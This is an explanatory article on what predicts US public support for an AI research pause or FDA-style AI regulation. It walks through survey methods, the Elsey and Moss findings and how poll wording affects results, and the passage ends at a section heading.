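# What predicts public support for pausing AI research or regulating AI like drugs

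## The two policies, the three attitudes and how surveys link them

Since early 2023, pollsters in the United States have repeatedly asked adults about two ways of restricting artificial intelligence (AI). One is a pause, a temporary halt to some kinds of AI research. The other is a federal agency that would regulate AI roughly as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. More people usually favour each policy than oppose it. People who expect AI to do harm, worry about it, or think it could end the human species may answer differently from people who do not.

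In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) analyzed answers from 2,444 US adults for the think tank Rethink Priorities. Respondents who expected AI to do more good than harm were more likely to oppose both a pause on AI research and an FDA-style agency to regulate AI. Worry about AI and belief that it could cause human extinction were associated with support for a pause, but their link with support for the agency was too uncertain to rely on.

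### What a pause would stop

The proposal became widely known through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies. Its signatories, who now number more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released earlier that month. Developers build a model by training it, which means adjusting it on large amounts of data, so a halt would have left existing products in use.

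The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The request was narrower than its title may suggest. The signatories wrote that they wanted a step back from the race to build ever larger and less predictable models, not a pause on AI development in general. They also asked for new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, so a person can support both a pause and a regulator. Pollsters have mostly simplified the request to a pause on "some kinds" of AI research or development, so respondents who agree may not endorse the GPT-4 threshold or even know about it.

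### What FDA approval involves

Under the U.S. Code (2020), nobody may put a new drug on the interstate market without an approved application. The company bears the burden of proof. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then in people, and sends the evidence to the agency. A team including physicians, statisticians and chemists reviews the data, and the agency approves the drug if its health benefits outweigh its known risks.

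The law also requires the FDA to reject an application if the safety tests were inadequate, if the results fail to show that the drug is safe, if there is too little information to judge its safety, or if there is no "substantial evidence" that it works. Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The FDA has generally expected two good clinical trials, though the statute also lets it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. According to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026), the agency's latest draft guidance promotes the single-trial option as a routine path without making it the default.

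FDA reviewers have six to ten months to decide on a drug after receiving a complete application, according to the agency's patient guide *Step 4*. They may ask for more studies first, and a company that disagrees with the decision can appeal. Under the U.S. Code, the agency can also halt a human trial that poses an unreasonable risk and withdraw an approval when later evidence shows that a drug is unsafe.

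The comparison with drugs suggests that an AI developer would have to submit evidence to a federal agency before releasing a system, and that the agency could refuse approval. Drug law does not establish what "effective" would mean for a general-purpose chatbot, or whether the agency's control should begin at training or at release. Some respondents probably picture a full process of trials and refusals, while others probably think of little more than "a government watchdog". Even so, the two policies differ in kind, because a pause would temporarily stop all work above some threshold, whatever the merits of a particular system, while an approval agency would be permanent and would judge systems one at a time.

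### Three attitudes that are easy to confuse

Expected net benefit is a person's overall judgment of whether AI will do more good than harm. In a typical version of the question, Monmouth University (2023) asked Americans by telephone whether AI would do "more good than harm, more harm than good, or about equal amounts" of each to society as a whole. Elsey and Moss offered finer gradations, such as "much more good than harm".

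Worry is how much AI troubles someone from day to day. Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worry in their daily life about AI's negative effects on their own life or on society, with five possible answers from "not at all" to "nearly all the time". AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) reproduces the question.

Extinction belief is a person's forecast of how likely the development of AI is to lead to human extinction. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people for the probability that this would happen by 2100. Two months earlier, Elsey and Moss had asked separately about the next 10 years and the next 50, offering verbal answers such as "moderately likely". The period matters because a person may think extinction very unlikely within a decade but quite likely eventually.

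Pollsters do not always separate worry from extinction belief. Monmouth University, for example, asked how worried people were that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. People could answer "very worried" because they think the outcome is probable, because they think it is improbable but dreadful, or because they lose sleep over it. Elsey and Moss made a similar criticism of a YouGov question on "concern", so they asked about worry and likelihood separately.

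The three attitudes overlap, but a person can combine them in almost any way. Someone might expect AI to do more good than harm, give extinction a 10% chance, and never worry about it, much as many people accept that nuclear war is possible without worrying about it day to day. Respondents don't have to weigh the risk against the benefits, though one could argue that a 10% chance of extinction should outweigh nearly any benefit. An illustrator who expects to lose her livelihood may worry about AI daily and still put the chance of extinction at zero.

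### What it means for one answer to predict another

The eight people below are invented. The good-or-harm scale runs from 1 (much more harm) to 5 (much more good), the worry scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (nearly all the time), and support for a pause from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

| Respondent | Good or harm | Worry | Chance of extinction | Support for a pause | Wants an FDA-style agency |
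|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 20% | 5 | Yes |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 0% | 4 | Yes |
| Cora | 2 | 2 | 5% | 3 | Yes |
| Dan | 3 | 1 | 1% | 2 | Yes |
| Eva | 3 | 3 | 5% | 3 | No |
| Finn | 4 | 2 | 1% | 3 | Yes |
| Gita | 4 | 1 | 10% | 3 | Yes |
| Hugo | 5 | 1 | 0% | 1 | No |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no such tendency. In the table, support for a pause correlates at 0.77 with worry and at −0.82 with expected net benefit. These are ordinary (Pearson) correlations, which treat every step on a scale as equally large. That is doubtful for answers like "a lot" and "nearly all the time", so Elsey and Moss reported Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the answers. For worry and support for a pause, it is 0.81 here.

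Taken alone, each extra step of worry goes with one extra point of support for a pause. But the worried people in the table also tend to expect harm, and some of that point may really reflect the expectation of harm. Multiple regression deals with this by comparing people who differ in worry but agree on good and harm. Dan and Eva both answered 3 on good or harm. Eva worries two steps more than Dan and supports a pause by one point more, which is half a point per step. Ben and Cora are one step of worry and one point of support apart. Finn and Gita are one step apart and support a pause equally. The regression combines these comparisons into a single equation:

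predicted support = 3.5 − 0.5 × (good or harm) + 0.5 × (worry)

The coefficient on worry, 0.5, is the predicted difference in support between two people who are one step apart in worry and give the same answer on good and harm. This is half the difference in the simple comparison. Real data rarely contain such neatly matched pairs, so researchers fill in the gaps by assuming a shape for the relationship, here a straight line. They also add background characteristics such as age, sex, education and political party. For a yes-or-no answer, like the one about the agency, they usually model the probability of a yes, but they hold the other predictors fixed in the same way.

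Comparing the coefficients 0.5 and −0.5 directly is a little misleading, because the eight people's answers cover the whole scale for expected net benefit but only part of the scale for worry. A standardised coefficient adjusts for this by measuring each variable in standard deviations, which describe how widely answers scatter around their average. The standard deviations are 0.93 for worry, 1.31 for expected net benefit and 1.20 for support. The standardised coefficient is therefore 0.5 × 0.93 / 1.20 = 0.39 for worry and −0.5 × 1.31 / 1.20 = −0.55 for expected net benefit. By this measure, expected net benefit is the stronger predictor.

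Eight people are far too few for either number to be reliable, and an uncertainty interval shows how far off they could be. The 95% interval for the worry coefficient runs from −0.55 to 1.55, so worry could be associated with much more support for a pause or with somewhat less. If 2,400 people had answered in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 0.46 and 0.54. Conventionally, a 95% interval is one computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Elsey and Moss used Bayesian intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the model's assumptions. Neither kind accounts for errors caused by a badly worded question or an unusual set of respondents.

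In these surveys, one answer predicts another if knowing the first improves a guess about the second. Even a narrow interval does not show that worry makes people want a pause. The April 2023 survey was cross-sectional, meaning that researchers questioned each person once, at roughly the same time. Worry may lead people to support a pause, but someone who backs a pause because a trusted politician does may then read about AI and begin to worry. A general distrust of technology companies may also produce both answers. Holding other predictors fixed removes only the influences that researchers measured, and only as well as they measured them.

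### Popularity is a different question

Six of the eight people in the table want an FDA-style agency: two of the three who worry a fair amount, both of those who worry a little, and two of the three who never worry. The correlation between worry and wanting the agency is exactly zero, even though most people want it. Only Ana and Ben are on the supporting side of the scale for the pause, but worry predicts support for it rather well.

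Real figures show something similar. Elsey and Moss estimated that 70% of US adults wanted such an agency to regulate AI and that 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all. Even if every worried adult favoured the agency, 42% of all adults would still favour it while hardly worrying, which is three in five of its supporters. So when worry doesn't predict support for the agency, that doesn't mean the public is lukewarm about it.

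## The April 2023 survey and its two policy models

Elsey and Moss designed their survey partly to check other polls. In the weeks after the open letter, the polling company YouGov had found majorities for a pause. Earlier polls, one by Monmouth University and one by the Harris Poll and the nonprofit MITRE, had found majorities for regulating AI. But the subject was new to most respondents, and slightly different questions might have produced quite different answers. Elsey and Moss therefore asked similar questions with different wording and new answer options. They called their results preliminary and worried that some replies might be "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot because a pollster asked.

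### From 2,523 volunteers to an estimate for the country

On 14 April 2023, 2,523 American adults took the survey through Prolific, a website that pays its members to take part in studies. (The methodology section of the version Rethink Priorities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the date as 21 April, but its summary also says 14 April.) Members saw only that the survey was about current attitudes, so people with a special interest in AI had no particular reason to choose it. It took about five minutes and paid £0.75, or roughly 93 cents. It included two attention checks, near the start and end, to catch people who were not reading the questions. After dropping those who failed the checks, did not consent or did not finish, Elsey and Moss had 2,444 respondents, or 97% of the original group.

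Prolific's members are not a representative sample of the country, and the researchers set no quotas for age, sex or any other trait. They corrected for this afterwards with multilevel regression and poststratification, a three-step method that election forecasters also use.

The first is a model that predicts a person's answer from their background. Elsey and Moss used age, sex, race, education, household income, party, region, state and the Republican share of the state's vote in 2020. Splitting adults by all of these at once creates a huge number of small groups, most of which have no respondents in a survey of this size. The "multilevel" part of the method pulls the estimate for a group with few respondents towards the estimates for similar groups, so that a few people's answers don't determine the figure for everyone like them.

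Next, the researchers worked out how many US adults belong to each group, using the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey. They estimated each group's party make-up from Harvard's 2020 Cooperative Election Study, a large survey.

In the last step, poststratification, they predicted the answer for every group and averaged the predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population. For example, if 70% of a sample is under 45, and 30% of these younger people support a policy compared with 50% of the older ones, the raw average is 36%. If half the population is under 45, the poststratified estimate is 40%.

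The method corrects only for characteristics in the model, which did not include how often people go online, an obvious way for a Prolific sample to differ from the public. Elsey and Moss therefore reweighted the sample separately by internet use, and the percentages hardly changed. Where infrequent users differed, they tended to be more concerned about AI, so a sample full of heavy users probably doesn't exaggerate the public's concern. Neither approach could represent people who never go online, about 7% of US adults in 2021.

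### How the questions shaped the headline figures

On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and it presented no opposing view. About a week later, YouGov asked a smaller sample three other versions of the question, one of which included a short statement of opposition.

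Elsey and Moss told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and briefly explained why "other technology leaders" disagreed. They wanted to reduce demand effects, which arise when respondents give the answer they think the questioner wants.

| Poll (2023) | What respondents read | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | More than 1,000 leaders signed; no opposing view | 69% | 13% |
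| YouGov, 11 April | Three versions, one with an opposing statement | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | "Some" leaders signed; "other" leaders disagreed | 51% | 25% |

In the last poll, another 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Supporters of a pause far outnumbered opponents in every version, by about five to one in the first poll and two to one in the last. Elsey and Moss thought their more neutral framing might explain why they found less support than the 11 April poll. That is plausible, but the samples also differed, which may explain part of the drop.

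It's less clear exactly what supporters of the pause wanted paused. Elsey and Moss mostly refer to a pause on AI "research", while Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), a press release about the same poll, describes a temporary pause on some types of AI "development". Respondents could have said yes with either university laboratories or the next ChatGPT in mind.

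The oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose one. Party made no visible difference, and supporters outnumbered opponents in every group the researchers examined.

In a simpler question, Elsey and Moss asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, similar to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. They estimated that 70% of adults would say yes and 21% no, with 9% unsure. Women were again more favourable than men, and this time Democrats were more favourable than Republicans or independents. Elsey and Moss suggested that some respondents may have pictured the pause as one that companies would impose on themselves, without the government.

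Other pollsters who used the FDA comparison found less support. Monmouth University had asked nearly the same question in January and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. In March, according to AI Impacts, the polling firm Public First asked about creating an agency "similar to" the FDA for new AI models. 50% called it a good idea and 23% a bad one. The 70% figure is therefore at the high end, and some of the gap may come from a question format that offered few options besides yes and no.

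The gap between 70% support for an agency and 51% support for a pause also isn't a fair measure of how much more the public likes the agency. Respondents read an argument against the pause before they answered and could choose a neutral position. The agency question included no counterargument, and people who were torn had to pick a side or say they didn't know.

AI Impacts warns readers of this poll that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda and may decide whether to release a survey based on its results. The think tank paid for the research itself, but it published several findings that are awkward for anyone campaigning on AI risk, including that most people worry little about AI and few name it as the most likely cause of human extinction.

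### How the models handle ordered answers

Elsey and Moss used Bayesian multiple regression to see which attitudes were associated with support for each policy, controlling for age, race, sex, region, education, income and party.

The regression in the eight-person example assumed that each step up in worry has the same effect. Elsey and Moss instead used monotonic effects, which let the steps differ in size but require them all to go in the same direction. Bürkner and Charpentier (2020) set out the mathematics in *Modelling monotonic effects of ordinal predictors in Bayesian regression models*.

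Number the possible answers from 0 for the lowest to D for the highest, so that D is also the number of steps between them. For a person who gives answer x, the attitude then adds the following amount to the prediction:

b × D × (ζ₁ + ζ₂ + … + ζₓ)

The coefficient b is the average change per step, so b × D is the total change from the lowest answer to the highest. The values ζ₁, ζ₂ and so on (zeta) are each step's share of that total. No share can be negative, and the shares add up to 1. The attitude adds 0 for the lowest answer because there are no steps to sum. The model estimates both b and the shares from the data. Since b can be positive or negative, researchers don't have to decide beforehand whether worry goes with more support or less. The word "effect" here does not imply causation.

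Bürkner and Charpentier illustrate this with four possible answers, or three steps. They set b at 100/3, which makes the total change 100/3 × 3 = 100, and set the shares at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The lowest answer adds 0, the next adds 100 × 0.6 = 60, the third adds 100 × (0.6 + 0.3) = 90, and the highest adds 100. An ordinary regression with the same total would add 0, 33, 67 and 100, and would not show that most of the change comes at the first step.

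The guide to brms, a software package that fits such models, shows how much this can matter. It uses simulated data on 100 people in four income brackets, whose life satisfaction runs from 0 to 100. The true averages are known because the programmer chose them. The predictions in the table follow from the guide's estimates.

| Yearly income | True average satisfaction | Prediction with equal steps | Prediction with a monotonic effect |
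|---|---|---|---|
| Below $20,000 | 30 | 38 | 31 |
| $20,000 to $40,000 | 60 | 53 | 60 |
| $40,000 to $100,000 | 70 | 67 | 72 |
| Above $100,000 | 75 | 81 | 75 |

With equal steps, the model overestimates both ends and underestimates the middle. But the two models have almost the same average step, 14.4 and 14.7 points, so a researcher who looked only at the average would not notice the difference.

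A model can also ignore the order of the answers and estimate each one separately. This works about as well in the income example, because every bracket has plenty of people, but less well for an answer that very few people give. Only about 1% of adults said they worried about AI nearly all the time, which would be some two dozen people in a sample of 2,444. An estimate based on them alone would be very noisy, and a model that uses the order can reduce that noise by drawing on the neighbouring answers.

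### What the models found

A fitted model of this kind contains dozens of numbers, so Elsey and Moss used it to calculate predictions. For worry, they held the other AI attitudes at their sample medians (the middle answers) and calculated the predicted view of the policy for each possible answer about worry, averaging over demographic characteristics. They did the same for each of the other attitudes.

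The predictions for worry therefore describe people whose other views on AI are moderate. The differences may not be the same size for people with stronger views. In logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no answers, a coefficient that raises the chance of a yes from 50% to 62% would raise it from 90% to only 94%.

People were clearly more likely to support the pause if they expected more harm from AI, worried more, or thought extinction within the next 50 years more probable. Each association held with the other two attitudes fixed, so general pessimism about AI, at least as measured by the good-or-harm question, doesn't fully explain the link between extinction belief and support.

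Elsey and Moss add that people who clearly expected "more good" or "much more good" than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. So the relationship may be steeper among optimists, with less difference between people who expect some harm and people who expect a lot. A model that assumes each step on the answer scale has the same effect could not have shown this.

People who expected more good than harm from AI were again more likely to oppose FDA-style regulation. Worry and extinction belief tended to go with support, but Elsey and Moss call these associations "not robust" without defining the phrase. They probably mean that the intervals around the estimates included zero, so the data did not settle the direction. The result is consistent with a modest positive association or with none.

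| Attitude, with the others held fixed | Support for a pause | Support for FDA-style regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting more good than harm | Lower | Lower |
| More worry in daily life | Higher | Leaned higher, not robust |
| Thinking extinction within 50 years more likely | Higher | Leaned higher, not robust |

Elsey and Moss published the sizes of these associations as graphs, without numbers in the text, so only the directions can be stated exactly. The simple Spearman correlations between pairs of attitudes also appear in a figure. The text does not show whether the most worried people were 5 or 30 percentage points more likely than the least worried to want a pause, or how much larger that gap was for a pause than for an agency.

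### Patterns that a one-way model cannot show

A monotonic effect never changes direction, so it cannot capture a U-shape or an upside-down one. Support for the agency could plausibly follow an upside-down U. People who never worry about AI may see no need for a regulator, while some of the most worried may want a ban and reject a regulator as far too weak.

Suppose that a worry question has four answers, that equal numbers of people choose each, and that support for the agency is 60%, 80%, 80% and 60%, from the least worried group to the most worried. The best-fitting line that never falls is 60%, 73%, 73% and 73%, and the best-fitting line that never rises is 73%, 73%, 73% and 60%. The two fit equally badly, so there is no reason to choose a positive coefficient over a negative one. A researcher would report no clear association, even though support is 20 points higher in the two middle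 groups than in the least and most worried groups.

A standard way to check whether a relationship changes direction is to fit a second model that ignores the order of the answers and see whether it predicts better, as Bürkner and Charpentier do in their own examples. Elsey and Moss don't describe such a check for either policy, so their results leave open whether any of the relationships changes direction.

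The problem can also appear when two predictors overlap, even if each looks regular by itself. Bürkner and Charpentier analyzed data on 420 patients with chronic widespread pain. Patients who had more difficulty moving around rated their physical health lower, and a monotonic effect described this well. When the researchers added difficulty walking as a second predictor, the pattern for moving around no longer ran in one direction, and the model that ignored the order of the difficulty levels predicted slightly better. They attributed this to the close connection between the two difficulties and to unmeasured influences. They still thought it more plausible that worse mobility always means worse health.

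Worry about AI and expected harm are also closely connected, as Elsey and Moss found when they modelled worry itself. It may be reasonable to assume that more worry never goes with less support for a policy, but it's a stronger assumption that this holds among people who expect the same amount of harm.

### What volunteers can reveal about associations

Elsey and Moss acknowledge that no adjustment can remove every bias from a sample of people who chose to join. This caution applies to associations as well as headline percentages. The researchers describe poststratification only for their population estimates. In the association models, they controlled for demographic characteristics, and the listed controls don't include internet use or knowledge of AI.

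Controls can adjust for differences between groups in how much people worry or how strongly they support a pause, but the link between worry and support may itself be stronger in some groups than in others. For example, each step of worry might go with 2 more points of support among people who spend all day online and 6 more points among everyone else. If the country were split evenly between the two groups, the average would be 4 points. A sample drawn almost entirely from the first group would give an estimate close to 2, and a larger sample of the same kind would only make that wrong estimate look more precise.

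## Expecting more good than harm, and opposing restrictions

Elsey and Moss compared three attitudes, and only the belief about whether AI would do more good or harm clearly predicted views on both pausing AI research and regulating AI like drugs. People who expected more good than harm were more likely to oppose each policy. Men were more optimistic than women, and independents chose the neutral answer more often than Democrats or Republicans did, but the models control for sex and party, so those differences shouldn't account for the result.

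People may oppose restrictions because they would lose benefits they expect from AI. They may also use the good-or-harm question to sum up everything they think about AI, including opinions relevant to regulation that nobody asked about. Or they may simply like or dislike AI and answer every question about it accordingly. All three explanations could be true of the same person, but they lead to somewhat different predictions.

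### The benefits that a restriction would cost

Suppose someone expects AI to do 10 units of good and 4 units of harm each year. A pause that removed half a year of both would remove 3 units of net good, which gives this person a reason to oppose it, though not a decisive one. If developers used the pause to make AI safer, and this cut the harm by 1 unit a year, the benefit would make up for the loss in three years. Someone who expects more harm than good doesn't face this trade-off, because they would expect a pause to reduce net harm even if it didn't make AI safer.

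People do seem to weigh AI's potential benefits when they think about restricting it. In September 2026, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 US adults. Most wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) attributes this to hopes of medical and scientific breakthroughs and to a belief that the United States must develop AI faster than China. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 about the moral version of the argument. About 36% agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI, 34% disagreed, and the rest took neither side. But these figures don't show that the people who agreed were the ones who opposed restrictions, or that this argument was their reason.

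The explanation that people oppose a pause because of what they would lose does fit the especially strong opposition among clear optimists in April 2023, since they are the ones who would lose something on balance. It also implies that people who expect more benefit should be more opposed, however much harm they expect. The good-or-harm question can't test this because it combines benefit and harm.

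### One answer that sums up many others

Elsey and Moss suggested the summary explanation for a different result. In their model, worry was more strongly associated with the good-or-harm judgment than with either the belief about extinction or the belief that AI would become more intelligent than people. They thought the question might serve as a "catch-all" for how good or bad people consider AI to be. They didn't extend this reasoning to the two policies, but it could apply there too.

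In a regression, a catch-all measure such as people's overall judgment of harm can hide the effect of a specific fear. Suppose everyone has five fears about AI, concerning jobs, privacy, elections, schools and extinction, and that their support for regulation and their overall judgment of harm both equal the average of the five. A regression that includes the overall judgment and the fear of extinction would predict support perfectly from the overall judgment. The coefficient on extinction would be zero because the overall judgment already includes that fear, even though it has a fifth of the weight in each person's support.

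In practice, people who expect AI to do good in one area tend to expect the same in others. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 for *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025). Respondents rated how advances in AI would affect jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and people's quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The five ratings had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.92, which implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between any two. A single factor accounted for roughly three-quarters of their variation.

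People who were hopeful about AI in one area were mostly hopeful about it in others. This is surprising, because someone could reasonably expect AI to find cancers earlier and also to put a lot of people out of work. CBS News similarly reported that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it.

So one question can sum up many specific expectations fairly well. The correlations don't show how people reach their overall view, though. They may form a view on each area and add them up, or start with a general feeling about AI and rate each area to match.

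### Liking a technology first and judging it afterwards

Psychologists were studying the second possibility long before chatbots. In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) examined why people who judge a technology high in risk tend to judge it low in benefit, and vice versa. This pattern is puzzling because real risks and benefits should, if anything, rise together, since societies rarely tolerate things that are both dangerous and useless. Alhakami and Slovic traced the pattern to people's overall evaluation of the technology.

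In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from a general good or bad feeling about it, which psychologists call "affect", because this is quicker than weighing pros and cons. They also had to address the possibility that people asked about risk subtract the benefits and report the net figure, which would produce the same pattern through deliberate reasoning.

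In their first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit. The researchers expected hurried people to rely more on feelings and so show a stronger inverse relation between risk and benefit ratings. For each item, they correlated the two ratings across students. The average correlation was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the rest. They also correlated the ratings across items for each student. The gap was smaller, at −0.45 against −0.33, and on the edge of statistical significance.

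The second experiment changed what people knew. Students at the University of Oregon (213 by one count in the paper, 219 by another) rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short passage about only the risks or only the benefits of each, and rated them again. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage had not discussed benefits.

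This was only a tendency. A passage shifted the rating it addressed in the intended direction only half of the time. When it did, the other rating moved as the researchers had predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31%, and moved the opposite way in 23%. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021), Efendić and colleagues repeated the experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relation between risk and benefit judgments across three technologies.

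The passages are weaker evidence than they may seem that students relied on feelings, because a student who was really reporting risk minus benefit would also have changed both ratings after learning about only the risk or only the benefit. The time-pressure result fits reliance on feelings better, but it comes from just 54 students. Finucane and colleagues accept that neither experiment rules out deliberate reasoning.

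None of these experiments was about AI, and many people seem to judge AI's risks and benefits separately. When Eom and colleagues asked about each, about 86% of adults thought AI would be at least somewhat risky for society, and 75% thought it would be at least somewhat beneficial. At least 61% must therefore have thought both. Adults aged 65 and over were the least likely of any age group to see great risk in AI, and also the least likely to see great benefit. Similar ambivalence appears in other countries. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people in an international Ipsos survey who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59% between 2024 and 2025, while the share who felt nervous about them also rose, to 52%.

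Perceived risk and benefit could still be negatively correlated across individuals in such data, because people who see slightly more benefit than average may see slightly less risk. But if three in five adults see both risks and benefits, a general feeling can't fully explain their judgments.

### Removing perceived benefit from a model of support

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, separated benefit from harm, which makes their survey a better test of the cost explanation. In May 2021, well before ChatGPT, they surveyed 3,524 US adults online, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and region. Respondents rated separately, on five-point scales, whether AI would benefit them personally and whether it would benefit society. They also rated their support for using AI, managing it carefully, and having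 the government regulate it.

The researchers analyzed the answers with a structural equation model, a set of regressions fitted together so that an outcome in one equation can be a predictor in another. Background characteristics and four cultural values (individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology) predicted perceived benefit. The characteristics, values and perceived benefit then predicted the three kinds of support. Each link is called a path, and its coefficient is read much like a regression coefficient. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that bring the correlations it implies as close as possible to those in the data.

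To test whether perceived benefit mattered, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues refitted the model without the six paths from the two benefit ratings to the three kinds of support. In a separate comparison, they kept those paths and removed the ones from cultural values to benefit and support.

| | Full model | Without benefit paths | Without cultural-value paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | 0.903 | 0.882 | 0.822 |
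| Root mean squared error of approximation (lower is better) | 0.059 | 0.064 | 0.078 |
| Variance explained in support for use | 47% | 77% | 46% |
| Variance explained in support for careful management | 24% | 22% | 9% |
| Variance explained in support for government regulation | 20% | 19% | 8% |

The model fits worse without the benefit paths, but not dramatically. The comparative fit index drops from a value the researchers classed as adequate to one they classed as poor. A chi-square test rejects the smaller model (a difference of 1,173.4 for six paths, p < 0.001), though with more than 3,500 respondents even small misfits are easy to detect. The researchers describe the evidence for the benefit paths as mild, partly because the full model matched the variation in support for use rather badly, and this problem disappeared when they removed the paths.

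The rise in variance explained from 47% to 77% is surprising, since removing predictors normally lowers it. It probably happens because perceived benefit and support for use are very closely related, and the smaller model has no direct link between them. Only values and background are left to explain the connection, so the model overstates how much they matter.

The model explains 20% of the variation in support for regulation with the benefit paths and 19% without them, but only 8% without the cultural values. The path coefficients, which the article presents as a graph, are consistent with this. People who saw more benefit in AI were much more supportive of using it, but perceived benefit was much more weakly related to whether they wanted it managed or regulated.

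People who expected the most benefit from AI were not clearly more opposed to regulation, as they should have been if people opposed it mainly to protect those benefits. That explanation may work better for a pause, where the loss of benefits is more obvious, but the survey did not ask about one.

The result from O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also seems to conflict with the April 2023 survey, in which optimists were more likely to reject an FDA-style agency. Both results could be right if support for regulation depends on how much harm people expect. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked only about benefit, and their scale for scepticism about technology already included statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Controlling for that scale would remove much of what the good-or-harm question measures. They also asked about regulation "by the government", which is vaguer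 than an agency that approves products.

The researchers also assumed that perceived benefit leads to support, not the reverse. They acknowledge that a model with different causal paths could fit the same data equally well.

### How the wording changes the number of optimists

In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. In April, Elsey and Moss found that 48% did. They considered this difference their largest disagreement with any earlier poll.

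The questions in later polls vary almost as much. Quinnipiac University (2025) and Quinnipiac University (2026) both asked about people's day-to-day lives and offered no "equal" answer. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) offered three answers like Monmouth's. An October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, asked whether AI was good or bad.

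| Poll | What people judged | More good | More harm | Equal or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January 2023 | Effect on society | 9% | 41% | 46% |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | Good or harm in general | 48% | 31% | 19% |
| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 | Effect on day-to-day life | 38% | 44% | Not offered |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Effect on day-to-day life | 34% | 55% | Not offered |
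| Gallup, 2026 | Effect on society | 9% | 39% | 52% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Good or bad for society | 42% | 57% | Not offered |

Within each poll series, opinion of AI has recently worsened. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the share who expect more harm than good rose 11 points in a year at Quinnipiac, whose latest poll reached 1,397 adults by phone. At Gallup, that share rose 8 points from 31% in 2025, but it had been 40% in 2023, so the recent rise mostly reversed an earlier fall. The share of optimists ranges from 9% to 42% across 2026 polls alone.

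An explicit "equal" answer clearly attracts many people, but it can't fully explain the gap between the Monmouth poll and Elsey and Moss. The neutral share was 27 points lower in Elsey and Moss. Even if all of those people had moved to "more good", that share would have risen from 9% to only 36%. The other 12 points must come mostly from people who would have answered "more harm" in the Monmouth poll.

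Elsey and Moss point out that Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may make people think of hostile machines. Monmouth's poll also had a smaller sample, at 805 people, and was conducted some months earlier. How respondents were recruited probably matters too, since people who take online surveys for money may be more comfortable with technology than people who answer the phone. Changing even one word in a question can shift the balance. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 42% called AI good for society, but 50% called it good for them personally.

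These differences affect associations as well as headline percentages. If researchers score "more harm" as −1, "equal" as 0 and "more good" as 1, the standard deviation is 0.64 for answers to Monmouth's question and 0.88 for answers to Elsey and Moss's. These figures leave out people with no opinion and ignore finer gradations. If each one-point step went with the same difference in support for a pause in both surveys, the standardised coefficient would be about a quarter smaller with Monmouth's question, because more people gave the middle answer.

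Monmouth's wording would also change who counts as an optimist. In a sample of 2,444, 9% is about 220 respondents and 48% is more than 1,170. The smaller group would probably consist of enthusiasts, while the larger one must include many people who are only mildly hopeful. A survey with Monmouth's wording might therefore find stronger opposition to a pause among optimists, but the estimate would be much less certain because the group is smaller.

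### Is the finding circular?

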